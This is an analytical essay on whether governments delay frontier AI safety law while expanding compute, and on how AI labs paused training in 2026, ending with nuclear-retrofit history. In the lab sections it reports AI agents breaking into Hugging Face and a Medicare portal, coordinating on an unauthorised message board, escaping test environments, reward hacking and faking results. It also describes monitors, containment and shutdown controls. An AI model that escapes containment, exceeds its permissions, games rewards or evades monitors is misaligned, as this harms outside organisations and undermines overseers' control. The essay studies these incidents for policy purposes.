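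In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, though for a different set of duties. These apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, or controlling a medical device. Companies would have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The amending law delayed the duties by 16 months for most high-risk uses, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first duties had been due to begin.

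The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act's requirements are general, and companies can most easily show that they comply by following detailed standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The Commission had asked for these by April 2025 but didn't get them in time. Several member states had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. These were real problems, but companies could have tried to follow the Act's own wording, at greater cost and with less certainty. The Commission was also trying to make Europe more competitive by reducing the burden of regulation, and it might have allowed less extra time in another year.

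The Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. That was probably wise, because companies help write the standards, and those that disliked the duties would have had a reason to work slowly.

The high-risk duties fall mainly on banks, manufacturers and suppliers of hiring software, and have little to do with gigafactories. Their delay did postpone safety rules, and it shows that even deadlines set in law can slip, but it has not left the training of frontier models unregulated in Europe. There is also little sign that the compute programme caused the delay.

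### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia abandoned a mandatory safety rule and then announced a new one within a year.

Early in 2024 the Australian Government said in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* that its "immediate focus" would be to decide which mandatory safeguards were appropriate. In September it proposed ten in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings*. Developers and users of high-risk AI would have had to test it, manage its risks, keep records and let a human intervene. The proposal also covered highly capable general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully predict.

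Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped the idea of guardrails in favour of existing laws, new guidance and an AI Safety Institute, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. In the plan, the government also aimed to make Australia a computing hub for the Indo-Pacific. Later that week, OpenAI and the data-centre company NextDC announced a A$7 billion campus in western Sydney. Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* and put the institute's budget at A$30 million.

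Australia's government said it gave up the guardrails because existing law was good enough. The Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, had recommended in August 2025 that it pause them until reviews had found gaps in that law. An economic adviser will usually have investment in mind, so it is hard to separate the stated reason from a wish to attract data centres.

Construction then grew quickly. In the first three months of 2026, data centres contributed more to Australia's economic growth than any other kind of investment, although companies imported most of the equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Australia will enact laws to govern AI*. In March the government published voluntary "expectations" for data centres.

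Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made them compulsory, at least in principle, on 15 July. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, he announced national standards that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". Large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and minimise their water use. AI companies would need artists' consent to train on their work. He planned to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

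His reason for acting now resembled Collingridge's argument. "We cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want," he said, and he regretted that the world had not limited social media a decade earlier. But he applied the argument to power, water, land and copyright. He said his ministers were working on national security and the risks of chatbots to children, but he announced no duty to test a frontier model, protect its weights or report an incident. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* notes that the general AI safety standard remained voluntary. Kimberlee Weatherall, one of the scholars who had criticised the December plan, was not surprised by the change. She told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot" (*Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*).

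*Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper released in September by the prime minister's department (PM&C), includes safety conditions for frontier developers but mostly concerns data centres. Those with a grid connection below 30 megawatts would be exempt, those up to 100 megawatts would face basic standards, and larger ones would have to meet the full set. Under a separate part on AI training, developers authorised to carry out large-scale training in Australia could have to meet minimum expectations on safety and security, including a duty to report incidents, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026).

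This is a condition attached to a stage of expansion, much like the terms in Biden's order on federal land. The paper was public before Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website, but officials may already have known when they wrote it, because OpenAI had told the government on 10 September.

### The Medicare portal and what followed

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got round access restrictions on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), though not sensitive personal data, according to Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). OpenAI later reported the breach to a general email address that staff checked once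 a day. Albanese told the public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

The next day the government set up a task force to look for gaps in the law. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said the breach confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report based on Australian coverage. On 8 October he described a law under which companies would be judged on how well they manage risks, much as they are by banking and workplace-safety regulators. According to iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), he argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies face competition, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. A parliamentary committee sent the prime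 minister its early advice four days later.

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), every frontier AI company that operates in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
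- allow independent evaluation of them;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish its safety and security framework;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. Information Age reports that one was to consider a new criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

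Charlton was partly right about existing priorities, since the September paper had already raised incident reporting. The regulator, the penalties, the independent evaluation and the possible criminal offence all came after the disclosure, as did an important change in scope. The September conditions would have applied only to companies that trained models in Australia, and OpenAI presumably trained its prototype elsewhere. A rule for companies that *operate* in the country would cover OpenAI and stop developers from avoiding the rule by training abroad.

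The breach may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and American voters had just shown hostility to data centres in the midterm elections. Albanese said those results reflected his July argument that AI companies will lack community support unless they earn a "social licence". The parliamentary committee had also recommended each of the six duties, though it too was writing after the disclosure.

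Australia offers a rough test of the British minister's claim that a government can regulate quickly once something goes wrong:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 2026 |
| OpenAI tells the government | 10 September |
| Albanese tells the public | 23 September |
| He announces the duties and the regulator | 10 November |
| The government introduces a bill | 2027, as planned |

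The announcement came only 48 days after the breach became public, which is fast. But the government had not known about the breach for nearly three months before that, because nobody had required OpenAI to report it. The bill will come at least six months after the breach, and companies will not have to comply until parliament has passed it. In September Charlton hoped to introduce the bill by the end of the year, but by November the government was promising only further details by then. Piper Alderman point out that the government still has to define a frontier company, a serious risk and a reportable incident. The government already had a drafting office and a consultation under way when the breach became public, so a country that waited for a disaster before starting work would probably take longer.

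In its final report, the parliamentary committee wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", and it would let developers who train abroad satisfy the rules through other countries' safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also proposes a licence for large data centres to enforce the standards on power, water and location.

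Australia's experience counts slightly against the argument that owners of data centres will block safety law once they have invested. The government toughened its position while data centres were driving economic growth. But the new duties don't stop data centres from operating, so the owners had little reason to resist. The site standards are a harder test because they could apply to several large projects already seeking approval. The government has not yet decided how strictly to treat data centres planned before the law begins.

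### South Korea, India and the American states

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to have a system for handling incidents. In October 2025, after the act passed but before it took effect, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 advanced chips, up to 50,000 of them for government projects.

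The government suspended fines for at least a year, so they cannot begin before January 2027. The suspension probably makes little difference to a large developer, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than the usual price of one advanced Nvidia chip. Companies would obey the law mainly to protect their reputation and their relations with the government.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. Compute gets 4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the total. The programme for "safe and trusted AI" gets 20.46 crore, about $2.5 million:

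20.46 ÷ 10,371.92 ≈ 0.2%.

Compute therefore gets about 223 rupees for every rupee that goes to safety. The ratio makes the neglect look worse than it is, because chips are expensive and a government can require companies to test their models at little cost to itself. But India has no such requirement. The official *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) recommend relying on existing laws for now. By then the mission had secured more than 38,000 chips, nearly four times its original target. India never promised a frontier safety law, so it has not postponed one.

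American states mostly attract private data centres with tax breaks, although a few also pay for public compute. California covered AI safety and public compute in one act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The safety duties took effect three months later. The public cluster, CalCompute, began only as a plan, and a group of experts is to report by January 2027 on how to build it if the legislature provides the money.

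New York, by contrast, built computing capacity before it set safety requirements. It announced Empire AI, a $400 million computing centre for the state's universities, in January 2024, and the first machine was running before the end of the year. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, in June 2025. That version would have taken effect 90 days after signing. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it in December, and the duties now begin in January 2027.

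Illinois has given large data centres a sales-tax exemption since 2019, and its annual safety audits of developers begin in 2028. All three states have kept their laws despite Trump's attempts to stop state regulation.

### The cases compared

| Case | Compute commitment | Safety requirement | Gap | What closed or widened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | July 2025: public AI compute to grow twentyfold by 2030 | Bill on the most powerful models, promised in 2024; no draft | 17 months so far | Widened by relations with Washington, the copyright dispute and confidence in acting later |
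| EU, general-purpose models | February 2025: €20 billion for gigafactories | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 6 months; 18 for fines | Closed by dates already in law |
| EU, high-risk uses | As above | Duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | 34 and 42 months | Widened by late standards and worries about competitiveness |
| Australia | December 2025: plan for a regional computing hub, with mostly private money | Six duties and a regulator, announced in November 2026; bill due in 2027 | A year so far | Widened by the December plan; narrowing since the Medicare breach |
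| South Korea | October 2025: up to 50,000 chips for the government | Duties from January 2026, fines from January 2027 at the earliest | 3 months; at least 15 for fines | Closed by a law that parliament had already passed |
| India | March 2024: $1.25 billion, 44% of it for compute | None promised | No end in sight | The government prefers existing law |
| California | Public cluster still at the planning stage | Duties from January 2026 | Safety law came first | One act covered both |
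| New York | January 2024: $400 million for Empire AI | Duties from January 2027 | 3 years | Widened by the governor's amendments |
| Illinois | 2019: tax exemption for data centres | Audits from 2028 | About 9 years | Frontier models as now understood did not exist in 2019 |

The gaps depend heavily on the start date. Illinois looks slowest because its count starts with a tax exemption from 2019, when nobody was postponing a rule on frontier models. Britain's gap would be six months longer if counted from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which first proposed the twentyfold increase.

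Governments postponed or dropped three important safety rules in these cases: the British bill, the European high-risk duties and the Australian guardrails. None of the three binds a company today. That sounds damning, but three is a very small number. Suppose that half of all postponed rules took effect within the time these have had. If the cases were independent, all three would still be outstanding with a probability of

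0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.125,

or one time in eight. They aren't independent, either. The same American companies lobbied in all three places, the Trump administration opposed regulation abroad as well as at home, and the same incidents in the summer of 2026 alarmed everyone at once.

The cases also cannot establish that building compute delays safety law. That would require comparing them with similar countries that promised a safety law but had no compute programme, to see whether those countries kept the promise sooner. Late standards explain much of the European delay, and Britain's relations with Washington might have stalled its bill even without a compute programme.

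The most useful difference between the cases is what a government has to do to postpone a rule. Once the AI Act had set dates for its high-risk duties, the Commission needed a second law to move them. It took eight months to get one, with less than a week to spare, and had to name new dates. Britain can postpone its bill by doing nothing. Australia's government could drop the guardrails in a policy document because parliament had never passed them.

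## Whether developers hold back until safety work is done: the record of the laboratories

Leading AI developers can change their own safety rules as easily as Australia's government dropped its guardrails. If they still hold back whenever their safety work falls behind, governments can more safely legislate later. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to hold back.

### From a test result to a decision

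Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework of if-then commitments, and all three follow much the same sequence, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each company sets a threshold for each dangerous capability and tests its models, typically during training, before release and afterwards. The testers try to draw out everything a model can do, because a less thorough test would miss what a determined criminal might find. If a model reaches a threshold, managers must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to continue training or release it.

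OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes known kinds of severe harm easier. OpenAI may train such a model before its safeguards are finished, but must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create entirely new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction.

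### What a missing safeguard stops

The three companies differ on whether a missing safeguard stops training, release or neither.

| Company | Training | Release | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stops at the Critical level | Stops from the High level up | OpenAI may loosen its requirements |
| Google DeepMind | May stop, if the company so decides | General release waits until a company body accepts the safety case | How much it adopts may depend on what others adopt |
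| Anthropic | Stops only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Stops for some risks; for others the company decides case by case | It need not pause |

OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Specifying safeguards is easier than getting them to work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, leaves more to the company's judgement. When a model nears a threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which "may" put further development on hold.

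All three allow themselves to relax their requirements if a competitor is less careful, so one careless release by a fourth company could give them all a reason to do so. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as the Greek site Liberal.gr reported, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. These are sensible limits, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

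The frameworks now have some legal force. California's 2025 law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the Californian and European rules, mainly covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only where they might get round human oversight, although most of the trouble in 2026 came from models in training or under test.

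### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years.

The words "to date" make the promise much smaller than it sounds, because a fifth of the 2023 stock is a shrinking share of a growing total. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, for example, by mid-2026 that fifth would be

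20% ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.7%

of what the company had.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to unnamed sources, the team never came close to receiving the promised share and managers repeatedly refused its requests. These accounts come largely from one side of the dispute, and OpenAI could argue that other teams' safety work should count toward the promise. But it doesn't seem to have published its own figure, which would be the easiest way to answer them.

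OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The company requires this monitoring for certain training runs and tests, so the compute used for monitoring rises automatically as those runs grow. The 2023 team, by contrast, had to ask for its share from managers, who could refuse.

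### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models if our AI scaling outstrips our ability" to follow the necessary safety procedures. As worded, this commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, of February 2026. It argues in the new text that it could backfire if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others pressed on (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose influence and the means to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead.

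The company gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Tests had proved poor at showing whether a model had clearly crossed a threshold. Governments had become less interested in regulation. And no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, particularly protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is plausible, but its new condition will rarely apply. When several companies release comparable models within weeks of one another, none of them has a significant lead. Anthropic is also the only judge of whether it has such a lead, and it could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not pause.

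Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals in place of the promise. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would manage this by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. Such deadlines can speed up useful work, but the roadmap would not have required Anthropic to stop training if it had missed this one.

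### Stops before anyone outside was harmed

Anthropic held back several times in 2026, while or after dropping its promise. One case arose during Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The model started reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks.

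A larger stop followed in April, when Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for about a month. Its engineers had been producing environments faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze they flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after repairs. Separately, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes all three measures.

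Anthropic later tested the effects of such flaws by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model would attack other organisations' systems to complete a task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. If the experiment is a fair guide, the month spent on repairs was worthwhile.

OpenAI also suspended access to a model after an internal warning. The company had given some employees the model, which was designed to work for long periods, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests and monitoring and then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

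These cases count in the companies' favour because no public scandal forced them to act. But the accounts come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic published its account after the summer's incidents, when it had reason to show it had been careful. Anthropic also admits that its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

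### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's first pause

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity test. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune (2026). The agents coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

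Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for that investigation. They could form their own view of how the agents behaved, and they report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But six days is a short time to read tens of thousands of messages, and they needed OpenAI's permission to get access.

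OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company cited the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, while staff strengthened the barriers around training and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

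Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it flags a likely breach of an important security boundary. The teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every test and training run in which models used tools.

The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

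This is the best evidence that a framework can work as written. OpenAI saw signs of a dangerous capability, held back training, improved the safeguards and only then prepared to release the model. In tests designed to elicit attacks on nearby systems, Astra attempted none, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted them 56% of the time. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests written to get round its training, up from 59%, leaving about one in twelve for other safeguards to stop. OpenAI set the requirements, ran these tests and decided the results were good enough.

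OpenAI also believes that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the July attack. If so, it had stronger safeguards on customers' use of its models than on its own research. That is a fairly natural result of a framework whose lower threshold requires safeguards only before release.

### Anthropic's pauses in August

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations without permission. It blamed an outside tester's environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test.

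Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped using the riskier RL environments for several weeks. Before resuming the tests, it installed a monitor that can block an escape attempt and isolated high-risk work more strongly. Outside testers had to agree to check before every test that the environment has no internet access, unless the test needs it, and to tell the model explicitly which systems it may touch. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

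On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses, some of which had probably begun before it gave that view. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause.

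In September Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. This is a serious weakness in any framework that begins with a test, because if the test misses the problem, the company never reaches the step where it would add a safeguard or stop.

### September: a second halt and a shelved model

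On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped any other use of them that involved tools. It contained the incident, and nobody has reported damage like July's.

OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of the research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, some of which had let them reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws, further restricted its networks and improved its methods for shutting down models. It can now stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its account in IT之家, a Chinese technology site. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

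The second halt was broader than the first pause and came before any known harm to outsiders, so OpenAI seems to have become quicker to stop. But the second halt also casts doubt on the August restart, because OpenAI had judged its research systems ready and its own agents found serious holes in them a few weeks later.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits staff had set. OpenAI had called the previous version its "most aligned model to date", so good results for one model were a poor guide to the next. However, the company did test the new version and act on what it found.

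### Safety cases for training

Supporters of safety cases want developers to argue that a model is safe before proceeding, instead of stopping only when someone finds a problem. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a training run will not harm outside systems. The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using it to decide whether to develop AI systems, as well as whether to release them.

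On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set the goal that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier RL run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

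Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the documents for a training run, and any one of them can veto it. The performance reviews of those in charge of training also cover safety. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a run should pause automatically if nobody responds in time to an urgent warning. Developers should keep records of what agents do in a form that the agents cannot alter, so that investigators can rely on them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (RL), not internal use or public release.

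The veto is better than a rule that only requires tests, because a run can't continue until several people have accepted the argument for continuing. But they all work for OpenAI, and they may drop their objections when a delay is expensive. A regulator could require the same documents and give the veto to someone outside the company.

### Since October

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One was the Australian government, after the Medicare breach. METR and Redwood had reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The company told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

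OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that models now need one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. It listed GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

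On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company has not said it will stop developing models. Its chief executive still considers a halt in development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

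| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical | RL on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | The same | One planned run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, testing | Unauthorised access by Claude models | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Internal tests briefly; all back by 31 August | Real-time monitoring, isolation and rules for testers |
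| Anthropic, training | The same | Riskier RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Monitoring, and human review where needed |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reaches the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Break-out tests, repairs and better shutdown controls |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeds set limits in tests | Release | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI's safety standards |
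| Anthropic, November | Safety work falling behind development | General release of new advanced models | Open-ended | Safety and security work catching up |

### Can governments rely on developers to stop?

People who favor regulating later can fairly cite these pauses. No court or regulator ordered them, and developers gave something up by pausing. OpenAI halted its most capable models for 11 days and remained one of the leading companies, which is evidence against the claim developers sometimes make that competition makes stopping impossible. Some of the pauses followed internal warnings and came before anyone outside had complained.

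But the halts in training were short. On the earlier estimate of $500 million a month for an idle campus, 11 days would cost

$500 million × 11 ÷ 30 ≈ $180 million.

OpenAI could reduce the loss by using some of the chips to serve customers. A company that accepts this loss may still refuse to wait nine months for a safeguard, or three years for protection against a foreign intelligence service. The pauses also did little to slow the build-out, judging by the largest builders' spending plans in October.

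A more serious objection is that safeguards can come too late. The frameworks assume that a company will discover a dangerous capability in a test and add the safeguard before anyone gets hurt, and OpenAI did roughly that with Astra's cyber capabilities. But before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses, agents had entered the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in the tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

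Further incidents are likely even if the companies learn from these. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar attacks as agents become more capable. Slowing down gives staff time to repair known faults, and in September it also helped them find new ones, but it can't guarantee that they will find all of them.

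The public record is also selective. Outsiders learn of a pause when a company announces it, but they rarely hear when managers considered stopping and decided to continue. Nobody can therefore calculate how often developers hold back when they should. Mandatory incident reports would supply some of the missing evidence, as would safety cases that an outside body could read.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes does not. He thinks even its best practice falls far short of what the danger requires. Amodei would reply that good practice spreads, because employees and customers choose the more careful company and its rivals copy it. The August pauses don't show whether he is right. OpenAI announced one first, but both it and Anthropic had suffered incidents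 and would have had reason to stop without the other's example.

The companies seem unsure how long voluntary restraint can last. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard. In November it argued for common standards that would keep careful developers from falling behind, citing the ground it had lost to competitors through its September halt, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If a rival releases a better model during Anthropic's latest pause, that pause could test restraint more severely than any of the summer's pauses did.

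## Whether safety can be added after construction

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took only weeks to extend its monitoring and strengthen the barriers around training in data centres that were already running. A government would lose little by letting developers build before adding safeguards that can be introduced this quickly. Other safeguards depend on the layout of a building or the design of a chip, and adding them to something already built (retrofitting) can be expensive or incomplete.

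A simple model shows when the order matters. Let *b* be the cost of building a safeguard in from the start, *r* the cost of adding it later, *h* the harm that occurs before the retrofit is finished, and *p* the probability that the safeguard proves necessary. On average, waiting is cheaper if

p × (r + h) < b.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build in, and nothing goes wrong in the meantime if it is left out. Waiting has the lower expected cost if the probability that the safeguard will prove necessary is below 83% for a $12 million retrofit, or below 10% for a $100 million one. Nuclear power, internet routing and genetic engineering give some idea of the values *r* and *h* take in practice.

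### Reactors ordered before the safety rules

American utilities ordered about 50 nuclear reactors in 1966 and 1967, before anyone had much experience of running large ones. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated nuclear power but also promoted it. Engineers, officials and environmentalists argued bitterly over reactor safety as plants grew in number and size, according to a history by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

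One dispute was about emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests at the start of the 1970s, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test rig was a poor model of a real reactor, but the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer be sure that the systems would work. It issued interim standards in 1971, wanting to settle the matter without a public debate that might put off buyers. At the end of 1973, after long public hearings, it issued stricter standards that applied even to plants already running or half built.

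The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a purely regulatory agency, took over the regulation of nuclear plants in January 1975. Two months later, a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a temporary cable seal. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, according to an NRC timeline. In 1980 the agency required older plants to protect at least one set of shutdown cables from any single fire, for example with a barrier that could withstand flames for three hours. An engineer can move a cable to another room in minutes while the plant is still a drawing, but many owners of finished plants wrapped the cables in fire-resistant material instead. In the early 1990s the NRC found that a widely used brand of this material could fail well before its rated time.

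On 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to demand better training for operators, changes to control rooms and cooling equipment, and more inspections.

The cost of retrofits varied enormously. In the mid-1980s Congress's auditor, GAO, reported an industry estimate of up to $90 million for each of the 35 oldest plants, or at most

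35 × $90 million = $3.15 billion.

The industry had a reason to estimate high, although some people inside the NRC also doubted that all the changes made plants safer. By contrast, a later rule on blackouts, in which a plant loses both the grid and its main backup generators, cost an average of about $2.2 million per reactor across 108 reactors, according to NRC (1997). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the industry's estimate covers many changes rather than one. Still, adding batteries and generators to a finished plant is far easier than rerouting its cables.

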